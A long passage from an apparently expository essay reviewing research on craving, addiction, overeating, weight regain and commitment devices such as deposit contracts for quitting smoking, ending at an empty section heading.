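The workers had a fair amount of foresight about how their preferences would change. Expecting to be hungry raised the share choosing junk food by 30 to 36 percentage points, so even people who were full took their future hunger into account. But they didn't fully discount how they felt when choosing. Being hungry then added another 16 to 22 points, although today's hunger doesn't predict next week's.

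When the snacks arrived and the workers could choose again, far more of them took the unhealthy ones. This is the result expected from present bias, and it also fits Loewenstein's account.

Choosing lunch in advance, before one is hungry, has a smaller effect. In one experiment in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?*, people who ordered ahead chose lunches with about 100 (10%) fewer calories than people who ordered food to eat right away. An earlier experiment at an employee cafeteria delayed some of the orders and found a marginally significant reduction of about 5%.

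### How far craving spreads

Loewenstein predicted that craving would narrow a person's interest to the thing craved. Hunger, for example, would make a person impatient for food but would not change how they choose between money today and money next month.

Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, tested for this narrowing in 29 methadone patients. Each patient rated 40 snacks and household goods by how much they brought drugs to mind. The researchers then chose 12 items per patient so that the drug-related ones were no more desirable overall than the rest. Patients bid up to $15 for different quantities of these items, once soon after taking methadone and once about a day later, and repeatedly reported how much they craved opioids. They had a reason to bid honestly because one bid could turn into a real purchase.

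Patients in treatment generally bid less for things that reminded them of drugs. This reluctance weakened when their craving rose, especially for larger quantities. Bad moods often came with craving but didn't have the same effect.

Biernacki and colleagues conclude that craving made patients willing to pay more for drug-related goods and not for others. Their estimates support a slightly weaker claim. In their simplest model, a patient whose craving rose from the bottom of the scale to the top would bid about $1.92 more for an item that strongly reminded her of drugs, and about $0.71 more for one that didn't remind her of drugs at all. So craving seems to increase what patients will pay for other goods too, though by less. The effect is modest and far from the "tunnel vision" that Loewenstein describes in severe addiction, but the patients were on methadone and none of the items was a drug.

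Studies of impatience give a less consistent picture. Psychologists call the loss of value with delay "delay discounting", and someone who prefers $50 today to $100 in a month discounts steeply. Downey and colleagues collected 23 studies that compared discounting in people or animals deprived of something and in those who weren't. The effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive:

- Of 11 experiments that deprived people of nicotine, only four reported steeper discounting, and one of those found it in only one group of smokers. Downey and colleagues think that the true effect is probably small at most.
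- Losing sleep had no clear effect.
- Opioid deprivation led to steeper discounting in all three human studies, but two of these asked heroin users to *imagine* being in withdrawal.
- Fifty students who had fasted for ten hours became much more impatient for food. They also became more impatient for money and music downloads, by about half as much.

The students' results contradict Loewenstein's prediction about money, although the larger effect on food is in the direction he expected. The effect of imagined withdrawal is also hard to explain on his theory, which implies that people can't easily call up a hot state by thinking about it. Heroin users may know withdrawal well enough to do so, or they may be saying what they think the researcher expects.

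Overall, the evidence suggests that craving can change how much a person values a particular thing without making her more short-sighted about everything. In one study, smokers deprived of cigarettes became keener to have a cigarette now instead of money later. In another, smokers who were paid to abstain for several days became less keen on the immediate cigarette.

Craving may also affect how a person reasons. *The Push and Pull of Temptation* reports three studies in which temptation led people in a cold state to think in ways that supported self-control, but led people in a hot state, such as craving, to use the same mental abilities to support giving in. If so, a smoker can't always rely on thinking harder during a craving, because she may use that thinking to find an excuse to smoke.

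### Wanting without liking

A person can want a drug strongly even when she expects to get little pleasure from it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that this happens because different systems in the brain produce "wanting" and "liking". "Liking" is the pleasure of having something. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward and anything associated with it, and depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting something on reflection, since a smoker who wants to quit can still "want" a cigarette.

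Much of the evidence for the distinction between wanting a reward and liking it comes from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped looking for food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Mice bred to have extra dopamine ran faster towards sweet food without appearing to enjoy it more.

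An animal can want something that it has only ever disliked. Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, before they could find out that the salt would now taste good. In another experiment from Berridge's laboratory, stimulating part of the amygdala made rats return repeatedly to a metal rod that gave them electric shocks.

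Wanting and liking are harder to separate in people, but some evidence supports the distinction. Richard Lamb and colleagues reported in 1991 that former opioid addicts would press a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine so low that they couldn't tell it from a placebo. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling or shopping compulsively when they take medicines that imitate dopamine, and often stop when the dose is reduced.

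According to Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system of vulnerable people over-react to drugs and their cues, while liking stays the same or declines. This change can last long after the person stops using. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), they defend the theory against rival explanations, such as habit and poor control by the front of the brain, and discuss extending it to behavioural addictions like gambling. The evidence is considerably stronger for rats than for people. Brain scans have often found a weaker dopamine response to stimulants in people addicted to them than in other people, although the theory might predict a stronger one. Defenders reply that a hospital scanner lacks the familiar cues that would trigger the stronger response.

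If the theory is right, it explains how someone can pursue a drug that she neither enjoys nor approves of without being wrong about what it will do. The error is in a brain mechanism, and Levy compares it to a visual illusion in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length. More information won't remove the craving, because the craving doesn't depend on a false belief. But the theory doesn't imply that people always act on the craving, and testing whether they do requires offering them an alternative to the drug.

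### Five dollars or a dose of cocaine

The neuroscientist Carl Hart and his colleagues offered regular crack users a choice between cocaine and another reward. They published one of these experiments in 2000 as *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*. John Tierney described the procedure in a 2013 New York Times article, *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts*. The participants lived on a hospital ward for several weeks. Each day a nurse gave them a sample dose of crack to smoke, and they then had several chances to choose between another dose of the same size and $5, in cash or as a voucher. They received the money or voucher only when they left the hospital.

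Participants usually chose the drug when the dose was large, but they often chose the $5 over smaller doses. Tierney reports that when Hart raised the offer to $20, every participant took the money, including methamphetamine users in a later study.

A fairly small sum, to be paid weeks later, was enough to change what these people did, even though they had just smoked crack. Loewenstein thinks that a small taste may be the strongest cue, so if any laboratory could produce Bernheim and Rangel's hot state, in which a person takes the drug regardless of the consequences, this one should have.

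There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants had volunteered for a study that supplied free cocaine, and they knew they would get more the next day. Turning down one dose is much easier than giving up the drug. Some of them may have intended to spend the money on cocaine, in which case taking the $20 meant getting a larger dose later. Vouchers for goods are harder to exchange for cocaine, and in the 2000 experiment they were less effective than cash.

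People can also refuse a drug most of the time and still relapse often. Suppose someone who is trying to abstain turns down the drug 95% of the time, and has ten opportunities to use it each week. Her chance of getting through four weeks without using is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. Her family would think she was a hopeless case, even though the same rate of refusal would make her look self-controlled in a laboratory.

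### Paying for clean tests

A treatment called contingency management extends this kind of offer over weeks or months. Patients give regular urine or breath samples and receive a voucher or prize for each one that shows no drug. In an early trial published in 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 cocaine patients the same counselling and randomly chose half of them to receive vouchers as well. Patients earned $2.50 for the first clean sample and more for each consecutive one after it, but a positive or missed test reset the value to $2.50. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% of the others. Their longest period of continuous abstinence averaged nearly 12 weeks, about twice as long as in the other group.

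Hypatia Bolívar and colleagues (2021) pooled later trials in *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*. They found effects of 0.58 standard deviations for illicit opioids, 0.70 for stimulants and 0.78 for smoking. An effect of 0.70 means the average patient who was offered incentives did better than about three-quarters of those who weren't.

The benefit shrinks when the payments stop. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 trials that retested patients, typically about six months after treatment. Patients who had received incentives had 1.22 times the odds of being abstinent, and the confidence interval barely excluded no effect. So most of these patients could abstain for long periods with weekly incentives, but many did not continue after the incentives ended.

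This is strong evidence against a general inability to stop. To test clean, patients must abstain for several days at home, around the usual cues, which demands much more than turning down a dose on a ward. The result also bears on foresight, because the patients already had far better reasons to abstain than a voucher worth a few dollars, such as their health and their children. They learned nothing new about cocaine from the voucher. It may have worked because it was certain and came soon, whereas the health benefits of abstaining are gradual, which makes it easy to put off quitting until next week, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's present-biased agents would.

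### Rats that choose company

For decades, researchers studied addiction by putting a rat alone in a cage with a lever that delivered a drug. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues added a second lever that opened a door to another rat. The animals had learned to give themselves methamphetamine or heroin, and some met the researchers' criteria for addiction. Almost all the rats chose company over the drug nearly every time.

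The rats went back to the drug if the researchers made them wait for the door to open or gave them a shock for choosing company. So the drug still appealed to them, but they preferred company when they could have it immediately and without a shock. This resembles what happened to the soldiers who came home from Vietnam. It also gives some reason to doubt that the older experiments measured only the power of the drug, since a rat with one lever has very little else to do.

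In *A molecular mechanism for choosing alcohol over an alternative reward* (2018), Eric Augier, Markus Heilig and colleagues let rats choose between alcohol and sweetened water. About 15% kept choosing alcohol, and these rats also continued to drink it when drinking brought electric shocks. In part of the amygdala, they had less of a protein that clears GABA, a calming brain chemical. When the researchers reduced this protein in rats that had preferred the sweet water, those rats switched to alcohol. The researchers also found less of the protein in the brains of deceased people who had been dependent on alcohol.

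### Brain disease or disordered choice

Loewenstein quotes two passages by the addiction researcher Avram Goldstein that are hard to reconcile. In one, Goldstein insists that a decision to use comes before every relapse. In the other, he describes Charlie T, a former heroin user who, after long abstinence, rushed out to find the drug as though an outside force were driving him, even though he knew it was disastrous. People who call addiction a brain disease tend to start from cases like Charlie's, while their opponents tend to start from the decision to use.

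In *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (2021), Heilig and colleagues defend the disease view. They accept that many people recover without treatment and that addicted people respond to incentives. But they argue that the recovery figures include many mild cases, and that severe cases involve lasting changes in how the brain assigns value to drugs and controls behaviour. On their view, the disease biases choices but doesn't abolish them. Augier's rats illustrate this well, because they were choosing, and a shortage of one protein influenced what they chose.

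Heyman counts behaviour as voluntary if it responds to its consequences. Hart's participants could be paid to turn down cocaine, so by this standard their drug use was voluntary, unlike Alzheimer's disease, which nobody can be paid to stop having. He thinks people become addicted by repeatedly choosing whichever option looks better at the moment, when they would do better to compare whole patterns of life. He sees this as a failure of ordinary choice that can be explained without brain damage.

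In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), Pickard argues that choosing drugs can make sense to the person choosing, because many long-term users take them to relieve misery and have few other ways of doing so. If she is right, an offer of $20 for an afternoon is only a small version of what they need. She also thinks clinicians can hold people responsible for their drug use without blaming them for it, so denying that addiction is a disease need not mean returning to the moral model.

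Levy accepts more of the neuroscience than Heyman does. He describes research suggesting that dopamine cells normally stop reacting to a reward once the animal expects it. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically every time, so the brain may register each dose as better than expected and keep raising its estimate of the drug's value. Levy thinks it is plausible that this is a malfunction, whether the dopamine system's job is to learn the value of things, as this account implies, or to produce what Berridge calls wanting. But he argues that a malfunction is a brain disease only if it is enough to impair a person in almost any environment she could reasonably be given. In some of those environments, someone with the same altered dopamine system is not impaired. He concludes that addiction is often a disease, but of a person in a particular setting rather than of a brain.

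His test has an odd consequence, which he accepts. If society could get rid of peanuts cheaply enough, a peanut allergy would no longer be a disease. Many doctors would say that the patient still has the allergy and has just been lucky not to encounter peanuts. A supporter of Heilig could say the same about someone who never encounters a cue that triggers their craving.

The two sides mostly agree about what the experiments found. Both expect an addicted person to take a good enough alternative at least some of the time, and both can accept that drugs change the brain. They still disagree partly about which conditions to call diseases, which experiments offering a choice between cocaine and $5 can't settle. It is also unclear whether ordinary alternatives are enough for the severely addicted minority. Hart's volunteers and the patients who stayed in voucher trials are not a random sample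 of the most badly affected people, and the rats that kept choosing alcohol suggest that ordinary alternatives may not be enough for some individuals.

For most of the people studied, though, the experiments suggest that they can override the appetite but do not, since their behaviour changed when the stakes did. Many of them had also joined a treatment programme and agreed to regular tests, which people who were content with their drug use would have little reason to do. But researchers and clinics chose the alternatives, paid for them and checked the samples. Someone trying to quit by herself has to find an alternative that will still appeal to her during a craving, and she will usually choose it while she is calm and likely to underestimate how strong the craving will be.

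## Feeding experiments and the return of lost weight

Someone who gives up cocaine can try never to use it again, but everyone has to eat, so overeating is harder to recognise as a lapse. Experiments in which researchers supply all the food have shown that a person can eat several hundred calories too many in a day without doing anything she had decided not to do. People who set out to lose weight are more like people quitting a drug, because they have a plan they can fail to carry out. Most of them eventually regain at least some of the weight they lose.

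### Eating more without deciding to

McGrosky, Pontzer and colleagues found more body fat in populations that ate more ultra-processed food, but couldn't tell whether the food caused it. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine extracts of ordinary foods with additives. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of these foods directly in an experiment on a hospital ward.

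Twenty adults lived on the ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on a diet that got about four-fifths of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet that contained none, in random order. This crossover design compares each person's eating on the two diets, so it doesn't matter that some people have bigger appetites. The researchers matched the meals they served for calories, fat, sugar, salt and fibre, and nearly matched them for protein. They put out about twice as much food as each person needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. Participants wore loose clothes and never saw their daily weight.

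Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, roughly a fifth more than on the unprocessed diet, and gained 0.9 kg in two weeks. They lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. Yet they rated the meals about equally pleasant. The difference was less than 5 points on a 100-point scale and could be due to chance. Their ratings of hunger and fullness, adjusted for how much they had eaten, were also similar.

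The participants knew that the researchers were studying how much they ate, but they weren't trying to eat less, so nobody's self-control failed. Lunch on the ultra-processed diet supplied about 250 extra calories, and the participants felt little that would alert them to this. In ordinary life, this kind of overeating would begin before the first of the four steps. Someone who doesn't notice that she is eating more isn't weighing a known harm or resisting a temptation. If much of the rise in obesity happened this way, the rise is poor evidence that people overeat against their own judgement.

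The food on the ward was also free, and participants couldn't choose the menu, which removed two ordinary influences on what people eat. Outside the ward, the fattening diet is usually easier to buy. Hall and colleagues estimated that a week's ingredients for 2,000 calories a day cost $106 for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the others.

### The same comparison in Tokyo and London

*Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake* (Hamano, Sawada and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar crossover trial with overweight men at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The men spent a week on each diet, with a two-week break between them. They ate 813 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, which the researchers attributed to less chewing, according to the nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024). They gained weight on both diets, but 1.1 kg more on the ultra-processed one.

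The longest of these trials, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), took place in people's homes. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues recruited 55 hospital staff in London, nearly all women, and delivered all their food for two eight-week periods, one on an ultra-processed diet and one on a minimally processed diet. Both diets followed the British government's healthy eating guidance, so the ultra-processed one included products such as reformulated ready meals and breakfast cereals.

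People lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The gap was about a kilogram over eight weeks, compared with 1.8 kg over two weeks on Hall's ward. Some of Hall's difference was probably water, since participants ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, but the gap in body fat also grew faster on his ward than in London. So the effect seems to persist outside a hospital but to be weaker, at least when the ultra-processed food meets nutritional guidelines.

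The London participants reported better control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet, but ten withdrew while on it, and none withdrew while on the ultra-processed diet. They also rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour and ease of preparation. A change of diet can apparently make cravings easier to control and still be hard to stick to, even when someone else pays for and delivers the food.

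### What it is about the food

People may have overeaten on the ultra-processed diet because of its energy density (calories per gram) rather than its processing. Hall and colleagues matched the meals for energy density only by dissolving fibre supplements in the drinks that came with the ultra-processed meals, and drinks do little to fill people up. The solid food in those meals had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed food (about 980 calories per half kilogram, compared with 530).

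But people don't simply eat the same weight of whatever is in front of them. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a reanalysis of the meals from Hall's trial, argues that people are sensitive to calories in calorie-rich meals. Another reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, attributes part of the lower intake on the unprocessed diet to a "nutritional intelligence" in how people chose their food. Apparently people have some ability to regulate what they eat, and certain foods weaken it.

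Eating speed is another possible explanation. Hall's participants ate the ultra-processed meals 17 calories a minute faster, perhaps because soft food is easier to chew and swallow. They may have finished before their bodies registered how much they had eaten. Nutrition Insight's *Ultra-processed food texture can reduce calorie intake, suggests new clinical research* describes a trial of food texture in which intake differed between diets by more than 350 calories a day. If texture accounts for most of the effect, a manufacturer could make an ultra-processed food that people don't overeat.

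Protein may also have contributed. The ultra-processed menu had slightly less protein per calorie, and participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both of Hall's diets, as though they kept eating until they had enough of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that the difference in protein content could explain at most half of the extra calories eaten.

One of their results is hard to explain on any of these accounts. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured how much energy they burned, with a separate menu for those days. In the chamber they ate about 2,650 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,630 on the other, so the particular dishes or the setting must matter a good deal.

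All of these trials were small and short, with between about 10 and 55 participants and lengths of two days to eight weeks, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*. On Hall's ward, daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. The gap in intake between the diets was still 459 calories in the final week. On a straight-line projection it would have closed about three weeks later, but nobody knows whether it would have. The trials are good evidence that a change in food can make people eat more without deciding to, but not that they would keep eating 500 extra calories a day for years.

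### How strongly appetite responds to lost weight

People who try to lose weight usually find that it gets harder over time. To find out why, researchers need to know how much people eat over many months, and people are bad at reporting this. They also need to study people who lose weight without trying, because a dieter's efforts to eat less hide how much her appetite would otherwise make her eat.

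Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016), in *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, found such people in a trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes medicine that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Patients taking it lose calories every day without directly noticing. The researchers used a mathematical model to calculate how each patient's weight would have changed over a year on an unchanged diet. Their actual weight loss slowed after about six months, and the researchers used the model to estimate how much extra food they must have eaten. According to NIDDK, the American research institute for diabetes and digestive diseases, the trial had 153 patients on the drug and 89 on a placebo, and the placebo group showed no such change.

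For each kilogram lost, patients ate about 100 calories a day more than before. Their bodies also burned less energy as they lost weight, but this effect was less than a third as large. A person who has lost 10 kg would therefore want to eat about 1,000 calories a day more than she did before the diet, though her lighter body needs perhaps 300 fewer.

Hall's *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau* expresses this as

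Δ*I* = −*P* − *k*Δ*W*,

where Δ*I* is the change in how much she eats each day, *P* is the strength of whatever she is doing to eat less, Δ*W* is the change in her weight, and *k* is 95 calories a day per kilogram. To stay 10 kg lighter, she has to eat 300 calories a day less than she used to, so

−300 = −*P* + 950, and *P* = 1,250.

She is eating only slightly less than before, but this takes as much restraint as cutting 1,250 calories a day would have at the start. The equation also shows why diets stall. If she can keep up only 500 calories' worth of restraint, her weight will settle about 4 kg below where it began, because by then her increased appetite and lower energy use will fully offset that restraint.

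These figures are uncertain because the researchers inferred what people ate instead of measuring it. The patients also had diabetes and lost only a few kilograms on average, so applying the estimate to a 10 kg loss assumes that appetite keeps rising at the same rate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, dieting differs from quitting a drug such as nicotine, because a dieter's appetite increases as she loses weight, while a smoker's cravings usually weaken after the first few weeks without cigarettes.

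### Hormones and television contestants

Blood tests show that the body's appetite signals also change after a diet. For *Long-Term Persistence of Hormonal Adaptations to Weight Loss* (2011), Priya Sumithran and colleagues put 50 people on a very low-calorie diet for ten weeks. Those who completed the study lost 13.5 kg on average and had regained 5.5 kg a year later. Leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that signals to the brain how much energy the body has stored, had fallen by about two-thirds by the end of the diet and was still about a third below its original level a year later. Ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates hunger, was still higher than before the diet, and so were people's ratings of their hunger.

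This fits Polidori and colleagues' estimate, but it doesn't prove that the hormones caused the regain. The participants were still about 8 kg lighter than at the start, and a lighter person should have less leptin. The study also had no comparison group, and 16 of the 50 dropped out. (Giving people leptin or drugs that act on appetite is a better test.)

A much more extreme case is *The Biggest Loser*, an American television contest in which people compete to lose weight through intense exercise and dieting. Erin Fothergill and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent metabolic adaptation 6 years after "The Biggest Loser" competition*, followed up 14 contestants. They had lost an average of 58 kg in 30 weeks, and six years later they had regained 41 kg. At rest, their bodies burned about 500 fewer calories a day than expected for their size and age.

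The data don't give much support to the explanation newspapers tended to offer, that a ruined metabolism had made the contestants fat again. Contestants whose metabolism had slowed most by the end of the show did not regain more weight, and those who had kept the most weight off after six years had the slowest metabolisms. Jennifer Kerns and colleagues (2017) found that the more successful half had raised their physical activity by 160% since before the show, compared with 34% for the others. With only 14 people, it is hard to say whether exercise kept the weight off or lighter people found it easier to exercise.

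### People who kept the weight off

Results published in 2014 from Look AHEAD, the largest long trial of dieting, were more encouraging. The trial randomly assigned 5,145 overweight Americans with type 2 diabetes to either an intensive programme of dieting, exercise and regular counselling or occasional education sessions.

| | Intensive programme | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight loss after one year | 8.6% | 0.7% |
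| Average weight loss after eight years | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Share at least 10% lighter after eight years | 26.9% | 17.2% |

Participants in the intensive programme regained nearly half of the weight they had lost. But of those who had lost at least 10% in the first year, 39% were still at least 10% below their starting weight seven years later, and another 26% were between 5% and 10% below it. Those who kept the weight off reported more exercise and weighed themselves more often.

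Effort may account for only part of this weight loss. More than a sixth of the education group also ended up at least 10% lighter, perhaps because older people with diabetes often lose weight through illness. The trial had also screened out applicants who couldn't keep a food diary for two weeks, and counsellors stayed in touch with the intensive group throughout. The results refute the common claim that hardly anyone can keep weight off, but they don't show how many people could do so without support.

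### Why genes and the food supply can both matter

Some people have to resist a stronger appetite than others, and part of the reason is genetic. Albert Stunkard and colleagues reported in 1990 that identical twins raised in different homes had very similar body mass indexes, with correlations of 0.70 for men and 0.66 for women. In an earlier study of 540 Danish adoptees, they had found that the adoptees' weight was related to their biological parents' weight but not to their adoptive parents' weight. Researchers have since identified many of the genetic variants involved, most of which have tiny effects. The best-known common variant, in the gene *FTO*, adds about 3 kg to the weight of an adult with two copies.

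The environment could have caused the rise in obesity even if genes explain most of the variation in weight and have hardly changed in 50 years. Heritability measures how much of the difference *between people* in a population is due to genes, not what determines the average. Suppose body mass index in a town ranged from 20 to 28 entirely because of genes, and cheap food then raised everyone's index by 4, so that it ranged from 24 to 32. Genes would still explain every difference between neighbours, but the food would explain the whole increase, including why some people now had an index above 30.

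The new environment affects some people more than others. Maria Brandkvist and colleagues (2019) compared Norwegians with different genetic predispositions to obesity over several decades. In the 1960s, 35-year-old men in the most predisposed fifth had a body mass index 1.2 points higher than men in the least predisposed fifth. By the 2000s the gap was 2.1 points, and both groups had become heavier. This pattern does not depend on whether the genes were once "thrifty" or spread through genetic drift.

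### What regaining weight says about the will

Someone could object that regain is much weaker evidence about self-control than addiction is. A smoker who relapses has resisted an appetite that her body doesn't need to satisfy, whereas a dieter is resisting hunger, which exists to keep her alive, grows as she loses weight, and can't be escaped by giving up food. If staying 10 kg lighter takes 1,250 calories of restraint every day for life, then regaining the weight would be better evidence of how strong her hunger is than of how weak her self-control is.

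She may also have changed her mind. After a year of feeling hungry, a person could reasonably decide that being thinner isn't worth it and go back to eating as she did before. She would regain the weight just as she would if she still wanted to be thin and hated eating more than she meant to.

The objection seems right about average regain, but it goes too far if it implies that dieters have no control. Many Look AHEAD participants stayed well below their starting weight, and deposits that people forfeit if they miss a target can also affect how much weight they lose, at least for a while. Addiction also involves bodily pressure, including withdrawal, so it differs from overeating partly in degree.

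Some dieters also fail at the second step, because they don't foresee how limited their success will be. Gary Foster and colleagues (1997), in *What is a reasonable weight loss?*, asked 60 women with obesity about their goals before treatment. On average, the women wanted to lose 32% of their weight and said losing 17 kg would be disappointing. After 48 weeks they had lost an average of 16 kg, a very good result for a diet, but 47% had not reached even the weight they had called disappointing. Women who expected to lose a third of their weight had probably not planned for how hungry they would be after losing a sixth, although a goal isn't quite a prediction.

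### Whether food can be addictive

If some foods are addictive, overeating differs less from drug use. In 2009 Ashley Gearhardt, William Corbin and Kelly Brownell published the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the diagnostic criteria for substance dependence to eating. Its questions cover, for example, whether people eat certain foods when no longer hungry and whether they have tried and failed to cut down. In a 2023 article, Gearhardt and colleagues reported that 14% of adults meet its criteria, similar to the rates for alcohol. They argue that people become addicted to refined carbohydrates and fats, especially in the combinations found in ultra-processed food.

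The American diagnostic manual doesn't recognise food addiction, and many researchers doubt that it should. A questionnaire built from the criteria for addiction can show that some people's eating looks like addiction, but not that a substance in the food causes it. In 2014 Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed calling it "eating addiction" instead, because they found little evidence that any particular nutrient is addictive in people. In 2025 Valerie Darcey, Hall and colleagues scanned the brains of 50 adults before and after they drank an ultra-processed milkshake, and found no significant average rise in dopamine. That counts against a simple comparison with cocaine, although responses varied widely from person to person and the scan may miss small changes. Nicotine also raises dopamine much less than cocaine does, yet cigarettes are addictive.

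Fewer people dispute that some eating is out of control. The diagnostic manual does recognise binge-eating disorder, in which a person repeatedly eats far more than most people would in a short time, feels unable to stop and is distressed about it. Many people who meet the Yale criteria for food addiction also have this disorder. Most people with obesity have neither condition, and some people of normal weight have both. Someone who resolves in the morning not to eat a food and then binges on it that night is acting against her own judgement, like the reluctant Doritos eater, whatever role dopamine plays.

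The dispute affects which remedy she should choose. If particular foods are addictive, she can treat ice cream as a former smoker treats cigarettes and never keep it in the house. If the problem is eating itself, she may binge on something else instead, and strictly forbidding certain foods could make the binges worse.

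## Field experiments in which people bind their future selves

Keeping no ice cream in the house is a simple commitment device. The economist Thomas Schelling described people who use such devices as behaving like two selves who take turns in charge, with the calm one trying to thwart the other. The philosopher Jon Elster defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. Schelling gave the example of a Denver clinic where a cocaine patient could write a letter confessing his addiction, perhaps to the board that licensed him as a doctor. The clinic would mail the letter if he failed a drug test.

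The doctor who writes this letter has completed the first two of the four steps, because he knows the harm and expects to be tempted. Researchers can test the other two in field experiments by offering many people a restraint, recording who accepts it and checking whether it works.

### A savings account for quitting smoking

In 2006 and 2007, employees of a bank in the southern Philippines approached smokers in the street and offered some of them a savings account (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*). A client opened the account with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and for six months could add money but not withdraw any. She then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back without interest. If she failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity. A rational addict would have no reason to sign, because the contract could only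 cost her money.

Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. Their balances averaged about 550 pesos by the end, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Only 29 of them passed the test.

The researchers gave everyone in the study a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, depending on how one counts the people who weren't tested. Their quit rate was about a third higher.

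The true effect of the contract was probably a little smaller. Only 21 of the 83 clients passed the surprise test. Even if the contract caused all 21 to quit, that is only 2.7% of the people who were offered it. An estimate of 3.4 points or more must therefore partly reflect chance, or an effect on smokers who heard about the account and turned it down. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that the offer itself may have influenced some of them. The weekly visits from a deposit collector may also have helped, since few clients would want to smell of smoke when the collector came.

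Another group of smokers received pocket-sized cards showing blackened lungs, rotten teeth and other results of smoking. Nearly everyone accepted the cards, but they had no significant effect on quitting, and fewer than half of the people interviewed a year later remembered them and knew where they were. The trial is only weak evidence that the account worked better than the cards, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

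The people who signed seem to have known that they needed help but to have underestimated how much. As one would expect of sophisticated agents, they were more likely than those who declined to say that they avoided situations that made them want to smoke (66% compared with 51%). But about three-quarters of the signers said they would quit within six months, and only about a third passed the test.

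One client who worked in a go-go bar, where customers kept offering her cigarettes, got her deposit back and stayed off cigarettes for about a year. She told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist, but that this incentive disappeared when the programme ended. At the time of the interview, she was smoking about 20 a day.

### Why the more effective contract helped fewer people

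*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared paying smokers to quit with also making them risk their own money. The 2,538 participants worked for the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were friends or relatives of its employees. Some could earn about $800 by staying off cigarettes for six months. Others had to deposit $150 first, and could get it back and earn another $650 if they succeeded. A comparison group received only the usual information and, in some cases, free treatment.

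Of the smokers offered the reward, 15.7% quit for six months, compared with 10.2% of those offered the deposit contract and 6.0% of the comparison group. But among people who accepted the offer, the deposit contract had three times the success rate of the reward. The table shows how both can be true by converting the trial's percentages into numbers per 1,000 smokers. The figures for people who declined are calculated from the others.

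| Per 1,000 smokers | Offered the deposit contract | Offered the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 137 | 900 |
| Accepted and quit | 72 | 154 |
| Declined and quit anyway | 30 | 3 |
| Total who quit | 102 | 157 |

More than half of those who accepted the deposit contract quit, but so few accepted it that the reward helped more people.

Comparing only the people who accepted each offer is unfair, because those willing to bet $150 on themselves were probably more likely to quit anyway. Halpern and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how the same people would have done with the other offer. Among the 13.7% who would have accepted either, they estimated that the deposit raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than the reward did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8). This assumes that these people's odds of quitting were already about nine times those of smokers who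 would accept only a reward. If the true ratio was above 12.5, which is consistent with the data, the deposit's advantage would no longer be statistically significant. So risking their own money probably helped them.

The reasons 86% refused are less clear. A naive smoker sees no need for a pure restraint, but this one came with a $650 prize. Ignoring the fact that the money was paid in stages, she would gain $650 by quitting and lose $150 by failing, so on average she would profit if her chance of quitting was above 150/800, or about 19%. Someone who was sure she would quit should have accepted. Many of those who refused may therefore have doubted they would quit, perhaps with reason, since only 17% of the people who accepted the reward did. Others may not have had $150 to spare, or may have hated the thought of losing it more than they liked the prize.

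The effects faded under both schemes. Six months after the last payment, only about half of the successful quitters passed a test for abstinence, and only the reward groups still did significantly better than the comparison group.

### Deposits for losing weight

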